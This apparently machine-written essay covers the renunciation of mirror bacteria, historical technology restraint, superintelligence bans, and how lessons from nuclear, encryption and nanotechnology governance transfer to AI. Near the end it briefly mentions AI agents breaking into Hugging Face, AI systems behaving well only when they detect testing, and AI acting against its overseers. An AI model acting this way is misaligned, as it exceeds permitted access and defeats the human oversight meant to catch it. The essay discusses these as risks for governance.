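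In March 2023 the institute came closer to the 1974 letter with a request that had a recognisable limit and a minimum length. It asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. But most of the thousands who signed it were asking others to stop, and no leading AI company agreed to pause.

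## Giving up mirror life before anyone could make it

In December 2024, half a century after the recombinant DNA pause, 38 scientists asked that nobody, including themselves, ever make mirror bacteria. The bacteria were probably at least a decade away, and some of the scientists had won public funding to work towards making them.

### What mirror life would be

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but they fit differently into other molecules. Carvone, for example, smells of spearmint in one form and of caraway in the other. Chemists call this handedness chirality. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each molecule, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA and RNA.

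Chemists can already make some mirror-image DNA and proteins. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking these down, so drugs made from them might last longer. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes such molecules as "not a focus of concern", although they may carry some risks.

Mirror bacteria would be living cells made entirely of mirror molecules. They could not evolve from existing bacteria, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule at once, so someone would have to build them. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, a December 2024 warning by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, explains that the danger arises because natural defences depend on molecules fitting together. The immune systems of people, animals and plants detect microbes largely through receptors that bind molecules of the usual handedness.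 The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

Mirror bacteria would also have trouble feeding, since much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness. If mirror bacteria found enough to eat, they might infect many kinds of organisms and spread like an invasive species, and nobody would have a way to remove them.

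People once saw this isolation from other life as a safety feature. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed mirror life in their book *Regenesis* as a contained system that would not affect other organisms. Church later signed the warning.

### How the builders changed their minds

The first warning came in 1992, after chemists made a mirror-image protein. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse quote a letter from two Purdue University chemists, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, who pointed out that escaped mirror life would have "a built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". A whole mirror organism seemed too remote to worry about, so biologists did not pursue the point.

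*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a workshop in February 2019 where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and settled on building mirror bacteria. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there, remembers that everybody thought the idea was cool. *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (DeMarco) dates the workshop to 2018, and Glass remembers 80 or 90 people in that account, but nobody objected in either version. The foundation then awarded $3 million for work towards mirror cells, and public funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology. Glass later noticed that the workshop had included no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease.

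The doubts came from outside the field. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, which had earlier looked into atomically precise manufacturing, began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including mirror life. Esvelt became worried and in February 2022 described the problem to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one.

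Through late 2023 and early 2024, a larger group tried to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity. It included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape. Then he realized that the body has to detect an invader before it makes antibodies, and that detection depends heavily on handedness. Glass says the arguments made him feel ill, because they implied that much of his work over the last 20 years might be leading to a catastrophe.

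Asking experts to break an argument tests it better than asking them to endorse it. But we still learn less about scientists in general than about those who signed the paper, because anyone who remained unconvinced had little reason to sign.

The group published its warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Adamala and colleagues recommended that:

- nobody should permit or fund research that aims to create mirror bacteria, unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe;
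- governments should prevent the production of a few precursors, such as a complete mirror genome;
- research on mirror molecules and most research on synthetic cells should continue without new restrictions.

They also rejected working with weakened bacteria, the solution that had let recombinant DNA research resume in 1975. Mirror bacteria designed not to survive outside a laboratory might still evolve or escape through human error, and once they existed, somebody could deliberately remove the safeguards. According to DeMarco, the authors included every researcher whom the National Science Foundation had originally funded to develop mirror life.

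### Two years of meetings and recommendations

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent mirror life, according to Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*. The public hardly noticed. Official bodies and scientific societies took up the subject quickly, as a list in MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026), in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, and other records show:

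| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The British government's chief scientific adviser chairs an expert meeting |
| June and September 2025 | Scientists hold conferences in Paris and Manchester |
| September 2025 | Germany's biological safety commission endorses the recommendations in *Science* |
| September 2025 | The US National Academies hold a two-day workshop |
| February 2026 | An American and a Chinese nonprofit jointly call for international safeguards |
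| March 9, 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board publishes a brief |
| July 31, 2026 | The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, publishes a prevention strategy |

The workshop produced the least agreement. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), its published record, lists individual speakers' points without endorsing them. Several speakers thought mirror molecules offered large benefits and few risks. One said significant evidence for judging the threat was missing, and another said it was too early to choose measures to reduce it. James Smith, who directs the nonprofit that had asked for the workshop, wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and look at the evidence again.

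The UN Scientific Advisory Board took a firmer position in its brief *Mirror Life*. It rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high, warning that mirror life could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity "in some scenarios". The board asked governments to agree on red lines, perhaps through a dedicated global forum, well before anyone could cross them.

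In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND researchers Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) took the experts' concern as reason enough to plan, without reassessing the biology, and asked how a government could stop something that any of several countries might attempt. They argue that adjusting rules as evidence comes in would offer little protection, because there may be few warning signs and the first organism might already be beyond control. They want the United States to work first with China and other scientific powers, to be open about its own research, and to promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects that another country is doing so.

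That last recommendation is the opposite of Szilard's advice in 1939, when he feared a German bomb and urged America to build one. The recommendation makes sense for mirror life because a second mirror organism would not protect anyone from the first.

### What people agree on and what binds them

Glass somewhat overstated the consensus in telling *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, a remark that opens *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). That September, Japanese researchers who build artificial cells discussed the subject at a meeting in Tokyo. According to *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), most saw no problem with creating mirror cells that researchers could control, such as artificial cells too fragile to live outside a laboratory. Most also resisted a red line when they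 imagined that their own work would cross it.

The Tokyo meeting suggests that the warning made a difference. The American grantees gave up a goal they had been paid to pursue, while researchers in the same field who were less involved in the American discussions often kept it. So the grantees did not change their minds simply because the project looked too hard. But Yoshihiro Shimizu, a leading Japanese researcher who had attended the international meetings, still thought the work should proceed if containment could guarantee safety.

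Very little of this binds anyone. Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (July 2026) that governments had "not yet articulated policy responses". UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, which countries are free to ignore. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and some other funders have said they won't pay for research leading to a mirror microbe, but that restricts only people who want their money. An international group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, with one co-chair from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is working on policy recommendations. If someone with private money started work on a mirror microbe tomorrow, most countries would have to look for a general safety law that applied.

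The number of meetings also makes the support look more independent than it is. Several people who wrote the warning helped found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which receives money from the Sloan Foundation and from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. The fund asked for the National Academies workshop and provides staff for the Carnegie group. At a debate in Geneva in June, described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), participants discussed who funds the science and the warnings about it. The question is fair, though the answer doesn't show whether mirror bacteria would be dangerous.

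### Where scientists disagree

The main dispute is over whether mirror bacteria would do well outside a laboratory. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Chikara Furusawa, who studies bacterial evolution in Japan, gives two reasons to expect this: they would be short of food, and they would adapt slowly because they could not pick up useful genes from ordinary bacteria. A strain that lacked some essential ability would probably die out before evolving it.

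Furusawa's argument is fairly reassuring about an accident with a weak first mirror bacterium, but less so about what might follow, since Esvelt expects that people who could make a weak one could soon make a tougher one. Other critics point out that some sugars already occur in both mirror-image forms, even on dangerous microbes, and that the immune system recognises both, though nobody knows whether that would be enough to protect us from mirror bacteria.

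Some participants in Tokyo said that anyone who claims mirror life is dangerous should demonstrate it by experiment. The most direct experiment would require making the organism, which is what the warning is meant to prevent. *Microbial Primer*, an October 2026 review of mirror bacteria, suggests studying ordinary bacteria living on mirror nutrients instead, because they face the same mismatch as mirror bacteria living on ordinary nutrients. If the ordinary bacteria starved, Ellington's view would look much stronger. Other researchers could test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. These experiments would not settle everything, but the two sides should predict different results.

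Estimates of when mirror life could be made vary even more. DeMarco reports that researchers expect mirror microbes to become possible in 10 to 30 years, at a cost of about half a billion dollars. A leading scientist at the Tokyo meeting thought that even 100 years might not be enough. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, says that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science".

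The most practical disagreement is over the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the machine that makes a cell's proteins, and nobody has built a mirror version. Adamala would not build one, because she thinks going from a mirror ribosome to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu replies that a mirror ribosome could make medically useful proteins more efficiently than chemists can, and that it is still far from a living organism. Ellington doubts the danger, but told the National Academies workshop that the ribosome might be a red line. Daisuke Kiga of Waseda University would draw the line later and check orders for mirror genes, as companies already do for ordinary DNA.

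Adamala's line seems better, partly because stopping would probably be harder after someone built the ribosome. A chief scientist at a biotechnology company told the Tokyo meeting that firms would probably sell a mirror protein-making system if customers wanted one, though perhaps only to approved buyers. Stopping now would mean giving up a hoped-for improvement in manufacturing. Companies and patients would lose much more once they depended on the system, and the next step toward mirror life would be closer.

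One argument against any ban, which the blog essay *Mirror Life* draws on, is that biologists have repeatedly called for moratoria on new techniques, starting with recombinant DNA, and that the disasters never arrived while the benefits did. That is a good reason to distrust alarm about biotechnology in general. It is a weaker reason to oppose a ban on one organism, because the benefits came from techniques with many uses, and heeding the warning about mirror life would leave most of those techniques unrestricted.

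### What made mirror life easier to give up

DeMarco quotes Henry Greely, a Stanford bioethicist, as saying that there is no guaranteed way to stop a line of research, but that an expensive project with no large commercial payoff is easier to stop than most. Four features of this kind made mirror life easier to stop.

Making mirror life would cost half a billion dollars, which only a government or a very rich backer could provide. A handful of funders could therefore block most attempts by refusing to pay.

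The world would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria. They might make mirror drugs cheaply, but chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways. Wataru Aoki of the University of Osaka thinks this understates the loss, because nobody can foresee all the uses of a technology before it exists. He is right that the benefits are uncertain, but they would have to be enormous to justify even a small chance of the harm that Adamala and colleagues describe.

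The scientists best placed to make mirror life were among the first to turn against it. When Adamala and Glass said that the work should stop, colleagues could not easily dismiss them as ignorant of the science or hostile to it. They had also given up research of their own, as Berg had in 1974.

Finally, nobody was selling mirror bacteria. No company had investors to repay, and no patients relied on the bacteria. A mirror ribosome would weaken this advantage.

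A fifth advantage is that mirror bacteria would make a very poor weapon for any government that wanted its own people to survive, since they would probably spread to the country that released them. Kalra and colleagues still worry that someone might wrongly believe they could control such a weapon, and partly for that reason want governments to share their risk assessments openly.

### How common is restraint?

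Matthijs Maas has catalogued about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed or gave up. His Verfassungsblog essay describes some that are stranger than the abandoned nuclear weapons programmes. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans to scatter radioactive dust as a weapon. English inventors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

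Many of these projects ended because they cost too much or didn't work well, rather than out of caution. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were both dangerous and very expensive. Maas attributes only a few of the cases to concern about risk. If such concern explained one in ten, the catalogue would contain 16 examples of restraint. That would be enough to show that restraint can happen, but not how often, because nobody has counted the dangerous technologies that people built anyway.

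Mirror life is a clearer example of voluntary restraint than most, because the researchers trying to create it stopped while they still found the project scientifically attractive. But the restraint has lasted only two years, and nobody could have created mirror life in that time anyway.

Maas also lists features that seem to have helped countries give up a technology on their own. These include a long, uncertain path to the technology with no profit along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike. In 2022, he thought AI mostly lacked these features. It now lacks the first completely, because AI companies earn a great deal from each step towards more capable systems.

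### Proposals to renounce superintelligence

Three recent proposals for AI are similar. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI.

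In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A country could sign the Compact and still build superintelligence that it believed it could control, so the Compact is not strictly a renunciation.

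The conditions that helped with mirror life look much less favourable here:

| Condition | 2025 statement | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable teams | Addresses everyone but binds nobody | Would bind developers in the United States, where several of the leading ones are | Could include China, a G20 member, if it agreed |
| Little lost benefit | Would leave weaker AI alone, but give up whatever only superintelligence could do | Would cost more, because it also pauses other advanced AI | Would cost little, because it asks for oversight |
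| Converts among the builders | Hinton and Bengio, but not the heads of the leading companies | Doesn't need the companies' consent, though they can lobby against it | Would need companies to cooperate with independent checks |
| No product | Superintelligence isn't on sale, but its precursors are | Might reach products already in use | Would leave products on sale |

A serious weakness in efforts to restrain superintelligence is that the people still running AI projects haven't given them up. Hinton and Bengio have as much scientific standing as Adamala and Glass, but they can't stop a company's work by giving up their own. The heads of the AI companies have warned of extinction and proposed limits, but they have continued to build the technology.

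Rivalry makes the difference larger. Suppose a government thinks that whoever builds superintelligence first has an 80 percent chance of controlling it. On an arbitrary scale, the government gains 1 point if it builds first and keeps control, loses 1 if a rival does, and loses 10 if whoever builds it loses control. Building first is then worth −1.2 points on average, letting the rival build first is worth −2.8, and nobody building it is worth 0. The government would prefer that nobody built it, but would still race if it expected its rival to. With mirror life, the chance of control is close to zero, so the result is about −10 whoever builds it, and nobody gains by going first.

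So a country can sensibly give up mirror life on its own, but most governments would give up superintelligence only if they could check that others had done the same. Of the three proposals, only the Compact tries to involve other governments from the start, and it calls for them to give up the least, while the Act calls for giving up the most but can't bind a foreign rival. A government that came to believe nobody could control superintelligence would have much less reason to race, so shared evidence about whether it can be controlled is valuable to any of these efforts.

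The proposals also need a threshold that people can recognise. A self-replicating mirror cell either exists or doesn't, but there is no agreed test for when AI greatly exceeds the best people at almost everything. The Act tries to solve this by banning precursors as well, but the magazine *Reason* objected in November that this would criminalise AI already in use. That month Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

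Like Adamala's line at the mirror ribosome, that ban would stop a step that is useful in itself because the steps after it might come too quickly to control. But no laboratory has a mirror ribosome, while AI companies already use their systems for a growing share of their research. Congress would have to decide how much of that use to forbid, and companies would have to give up something that already speeds up their work.

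## Testing whether a lesson carries over to superintelligence

People often apply a lesson from history where it doesn't fit because they leave out the circumstances that made it true. For example, the fact that scientists gave up mirror bacteria doesn't show that AI researchers could give up superintelligence. Mirror bacteria were easier to give up because they were expensive and had no market.

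### A procedure for transferring lessons

Four steps help to catch this mistake:

1. State the lesson as a conditional: if certain conditions hold, a measure will have a certain effect.
2. List the conditions behind the original result, including any that people at the time took for granted.
3. Check whether each condition holds for superintelligence.
4. For each missing condition, say what could do the same job. If nothing can, narrow the lesson or drop it.

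People often cite the control of nuclear weapons as a model for AI. President John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have such weapons by the 1970s. According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer, 2024), only ten states have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. The lesson is that inspection can slow a weapon's spread if the weapon needs a scarce material that inspectors can track and the major governments agree that its spread is dangerous. This is narrower than the claim that international inspection can contain a dangerous technology.

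Neither condition fully holds for AI. Advanced chips are scarce, but they are harder to detect than radioactive material, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. A thief can also copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, which is impossible with uranium. Strong security at AI companies could partly make up for this, but a company that publishes its weights can't take them back. Technical measures can't replace agreement among governments. Inspectors might use chips to find the largest projects, but they probably couldn't stop the results from spreading.

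The opposite mistake is to treat each technology as so new that nothing carries over. *From Nano to Quantum*, a 2025 paper on the ethics of quantum technology, accepts an earlier remark that studies of a technology's social effects must "reinvent themselves again and again". It still recommends adapting what people learned about nanotechnology, because otherwise each new field repeats old work.

### Choosing an analogy

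Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. The comparison asks how dangerous each technology was, whether it had both military and civilian uses, how hard it was to enter the field, and whether governments could control something physical. It suggests different models for different kinds of AI:

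- If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, governments can borrow from nuclear control.
- If it poses little danger, they can leave most standards to private bodies, as they did with the internet.
- If it is dangerous but cheap to build, they can borrow from genetic engineering, where trusted scientific institutions helped researchers agree on rules.

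Sorting capabilities into categories is more useful than looking for the single best analogy, but a capability may not stay in one category. As the compute it requires falls, the genetic engineering model may fit it better than the nuclear one. Rules based on the nuclear model therefore need a plan for when the capability requires little compute.

Governments can struggle to control a technology that is cheap and useful, as the US did with encryption. In the 1970s academic researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The US National Security Agency feared that it would lose access to foreign communications. After a clumsy attempt to use arms-export rules against a scientific meeting, it negotiated with academics, who accepted a limited security review. That consensus broke down as banks and online shops began to need strong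 encryption. In 1996 a National Academies report criticized the government's restrictions on exporting encryption, and within a few years the government dropped most of them. The restrictions probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway. The restrictions also led engineers to build deliberately weak "export-grade" settings into some products, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to the practice in 2023.

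Genetic engineering shows why it helps to look at more than one case. Scientists kept to the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments. But in 2015 scientists called for a moratorium on heritable changes to human embryos, and three years later a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. Vermeer points out that the earlier discussion concerned the safety of particular experiments, while the later one also involved ethics, more interest groups and more money. Someone who studied only the 1974 pause could easily have missed how much these differences mattered.

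Vermeer's comparison treats the genetic engineering of 1975 as having no military use, partly because of the international ban on biological weapons. That classification is doubtful, because Soviet scientists used recombinant DNA in weapons work despite the ban. The case therefore shows that civilian scientists can agree on rules, but not that their agreement restrains a secret military programme.

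Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. Critics of the analogy object that AI has many ordinary uses, is mostly in private hands and is hard to monitor. Hatz accepts these differences but finds three uses of the analogy that don't require close similarity:

- It supplies concepts. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", for example, adapts nuclear deterrence: rival powers would hold back from a race to superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's project.
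- It supplies warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locks in one country's lead may fail for the same reason.
- It makes bold proposals easier to discuss. Leading statesmen seriously considered giving up national control of the bomb, so comparable ideas for AI need not sound absurd.

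Warnings are the most useful of these lessons, because a difference between the technologies can itself show that a policy won't work. Borrowed concepts such as deterrence can mislead. The threat of sabotage deters a rival only if each side can tell how close the other is to superintelligence, which is harder than detecting a missile launch. The Baruch Plan, a bold 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed, so it shows only that people once took the idea seriously.

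The review can't show how often the analogy helps. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so the review probably leaves out some historians who thought nuclear history had little to teach. Hatz also notes that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can check how different choices would have turned out.

### Did early consultation keep nanotechnology on course?

In 2023 Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley argued in The Conversation that nanotechnology "got it right" by involving many kinds of people early. Officials and scientists consulted activists, educators and others who knew little about the technical details. According to Maynard and Dudley, these discussions led to partnerships, technical standards and international work that allowed the field to thrive. They complained that American AI policy relied too heavily on company chiefs and technical experts.

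Maynard is partly judging his own work. He co-chaired the federal working group on nanotechnology's environmental and health effects and was chief science adviser to the Wilson Center's project on the technology.

The lesson is that if developers and officials consult many groups early, a new technology will avoid serious harm and public rejection. The rival explanation for nanotechnology's good result is that its extreme risk never became real. Nobody built self-copying machines, so nobody had to control them, and most of the public paid no attention to the consultations or the technology. Both explanations predict that result, so we can't use it to tell which is right.

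Better evidence would be a decision that changed because of an outsider's comment. The 2008 citizens' forum is not known to have changed any research programme, whereas legal orders from the Environmental Protection Agency did restrict what manufacturers could do. The internet is also a difficult case for Maynard and Dudley. Engineers designed it largely among themselves, without a comparable effort to consult the public, and it thrived. But Vermeer notes that a different design for the system that matches website names to numerical addresses might have made censorship harder. People with other concerns might have suggested that in time.

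The next step is to check the conditions that made nanotechnology's consultations look successful:

| Condition in nanotechnology | Does it hold for superintelligence? | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The worst danger stayed out of reach | Nobody can count on this, since companies are trying to build the capability | Independent tests before each major step, and an authority that can stop the work |
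| Outsiders could understand the likely harms, such as breathing in particles | Yes for job losses and many kinds of misuse, less so for loss of control | Plain reports from assessors whom the companies don't pay |
| Agencies had legal powers over the products | Only partly, because much of the risk arises inside laboratories | A law that covers internal use and makes an agency respond to recommendations |
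| People had years to talk | Perhaps not | Standing panels that can meet within weeks |

A smaller lesson that does carry over is that outsiders can judge what a technology would mean for them without understanding how it works. The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did so with recombinant DNA. Outsiders also have as much right as engineers to say how much risk is acceptable and who should share the gains. Consulting them can improve the decision to continue or stop, though it can't make an uncontrollable system safe.

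### Do past false alarms make this warning less likely to be true?

The blog post *the doomers were right*, by algon33, rejects another popular lesson, that people have always predicted disaster from new technology and have always been wrong. The predictions it cites include fears that television would destroy people's ability to read and that coffee shops would destroy the social order. It names the AI scientist Yann LeCun as someone who has compared worries about AI with earlier ones.

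Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. It suggests that expectations of a technological apocalypse may have a common social cause, because so many people have held them and the ideas have spread in such similar ways. But a social cause could explain why people believe a warning whether or not it is true, so each prediction still needs to be judged on its own reasoning, as the essay grants.

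Even on its own terms, the argument proves less than its supporters think. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event when we know only how often it has happened so far. Add one to the number of times it has happened, and divide by the number of trials plus two. If ten warnings of catastrophe have all failed, the chance that the next is right is:

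(0 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 1/12, or about 8 percent

An 8 percent chance of catastrophe would be far too high to ignore. Bringing the figure down to 1 percent would take 98 failures in a row.

The 8 percent is not a serious estimate of the risk from AI, because Laplace's rule assumes a 50 percent chance before the first trial. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found that assumption implausibly high when forecasting the arrival of human-level AI, and replaced it with starting chances based on similar technologies. Applying the same method to ten failed warnings gives:

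| Chance we give the first warning | Chance for the next one after ten failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 12 (8.3%) |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 (5%) |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 110 (0.9%) |

Someone who starts with an estimate of 1 in 100 barely changes it after ten failed warnings. Their estimate is low almost entirely because it started low, and the failed warnings can't justify that starting point.

The answer also depends on what we count. If the ten warnings concerned only three technologies, we might count three trials instead of ten, and Laplace's rule would give 1/5, or 20 percent. Some warnings may not have come true because people acted on them. Others, such as the one about mirror bacteria, are still unresolved. If nobody ever makes mirror bacteria, that warning may also come to look like a false alarm.

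A different set of cases can reverse the argument. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 supposed cases of governments overreacting to a health or environmental risk. It counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the risk and strong evidence later showed that the risk did not exist. Only four qualified: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 risks were real, including acid rain, and the evidence on another third was unsettled.

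If about 29 of the 88 warnings were right, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one is right at roughly one in three. Leaving out the unsettled cases raises that to about one in two. Many of the cases came from critics of regulation, who had offered them as examples of false alarms, so a fairer sample might contain a larger share of correct warnings.

There are also good reasons not to rely on those figures. The count of four leaves out false alarms that no government acted on, such as the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, although the calculation above treats them as failures. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to an earlier publication of the count because it labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. A warning about acid rain is also a poor guide to a warning about human extinction. The answer can be below 1 percent or about half,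 depending on the choice of cases and starting point.

Warnings of extinction have a further problem. Nobody would be left to count one that came true, so the list of past warnings would contain only those that didn't, however dangerous the past had been. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) shows how this might distort our estimates. Its example amounts to imagining 1,000 planets, each with a 50 percent chance of a disaster that leaves survivors only one time in ten. Disaster strikes 500 planets and leaves survivors on 50. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only those 50, or one in eleven, have a disaster in their history. The true rate is 5.5 times as high. The paper concludes that past frequencies should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

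Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that our survival is evidence that such disasters are rare, which cancels the distortion. A Martian watching Earth from safety would have essentially the same evidence as we do and should reach the same estimate.

The reply is convincing, but the argument from false alarms is still weak. If each of ten past dangers had had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, we would have survived all ten only about once in a thousand times, so we can be fairly sure the risks were lower than that. But if each had had a 5 percent chance, we would have survived all ten about 60 percent of the time, so our survival doesn't rule out risks of that size. Thomas also notes that we have little evidence for judging the risk of a new kind of catastrophe.

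A more useful question is why the earlier warnings did not come true. Nobody built self-copying machines, and hardly anyone was paid to try. Recombinant DNA turned out to be safe because the laboratory bacteria were harmless, and experts could establish this by experiment. If either reason applied to superintelligence, the warnings about it would probably not come true either. But companies are spending heavily to build it, and no experiment has shown that people could control it.

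Sceptics can fairly ask for a detailed account of how the catastrophe would happen. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains why this is hard to give. Any route to extinction that a person can describe can be found without superhuman intelligence, and people hesitate to publish such routes. These difficulties excuse some vagueness, but a vague warning is still weaker evidence than one scientists can test, such as the warning about long, stiff nanotubes.

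### Comparing the cases

Six features affect whether a lesson from nanotechnology or biology carries over:

| Feature | Molecular assemblers | Engineered nanomaterials | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mirror bacteria | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Very little | Strong for some products | Little yet | Very little | Extremely strong |
| Capable actors | None; few are trying | Many companies | A growing number of laboratories | None yet | None yet; several companies are trying |
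| Visibility of progress | Fair, through published experiments | Good for materials, poor for their use in products | Good, in a small and open field | Good, through papers and grants | Mixed, because companies keep their strongest systems private |
| Speed | Decades | Years | Months | Probably a decade or more | Large advances within months |
| Chance to learn from small failures | Good in a fixed factory, poor with free replicators | Good, through animal tests and workplace monitoring | Good for most experiments | Poor, because the first escape might be irreversible | Good with present systems, perhaps none after loss of control |
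| Can it act against its overseers? | No, though a replicator could spread | No | No, though bacteria can spread and evolve | No, though they could spread and evolve | Possibly |

Unlike assemblers and mirror bacteria, superintelligence has precursors that already fail in ways people can study, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Developers can learn from these failures as long as they stay small and someone notices them.

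The last row has no good precedent in the other cases. A capable AI system might behave well during a test because it detects that it is being tested, so a good result would be much less reassuring than in those cases. Bacteria may evolve around a safeguard, but they can't work out what an inspector is looking for, and a nanotube has the same effect on a mouse whether or not anyone is watching.

Any lesson that depends on testing a sample and trusting the result therefore needs a replacement for superintelligence. Developers could use tests that a system can't distinguish from ordinary work and monitoring that it can't influence. Nobody yet knows how well either would work on a system more capable than the people who designed the tests and monitoring.

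### AI could speed up the other technologies

These dangers are also linked. Nielsen argues that superintelligence could speed up all of science, and so let a small group make a devastating pathogen or self-copying machines sooner. Even a perfectly obedient system could do this if its user asked for the wrong thing, so keeping control of AI would not remove the danger.

The usual objection is that experiments, rather than ideas, often limit the pace of science. Nielsen accepts that some of these delays would remain, but expects superintelligence to remove many others. Both points apply to molecular manufacturing. AI could help chemists design better tool molecules and predict which bonds will break, but they would still have to test the designs in slow experiments. In biology, AI could plan experiments much faster than cells grow, so researchers would still have to wait for the cells.

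A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the connection matters. Suppose superintelligence has a 40 percent chance of arriving by a certain date. Suppose also that molecular manufacturing has a 30 percent chance of arriving by then if superintelligence does, but only a 2 percent chance otherwise. Its overall chance is:

(0.40 × 0.30) + (0.60 × 0.02) = 0.132, or about 13 percent

About nine-tenths of that chance comes from futures in which superintelligence has also arrived. A government that planned for the two technologies separately might expect to face them one at a time, but it would more likely face both at once. Molecular manufacturing might also advance AI by making computers cheaper and faster.

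AI could also undo some of the conditions that made restraint possible. If it made mirror bacteria cheap to create, for example, a few funders could no longer prevent their creation by refusing to fund it. People who monitor mirror life or molecular manufacturing should therefore decide now which advances in AI would lead them to reassess the risk. One such advance would be an AI system that designs and builds a complex molecular machine with little human help.
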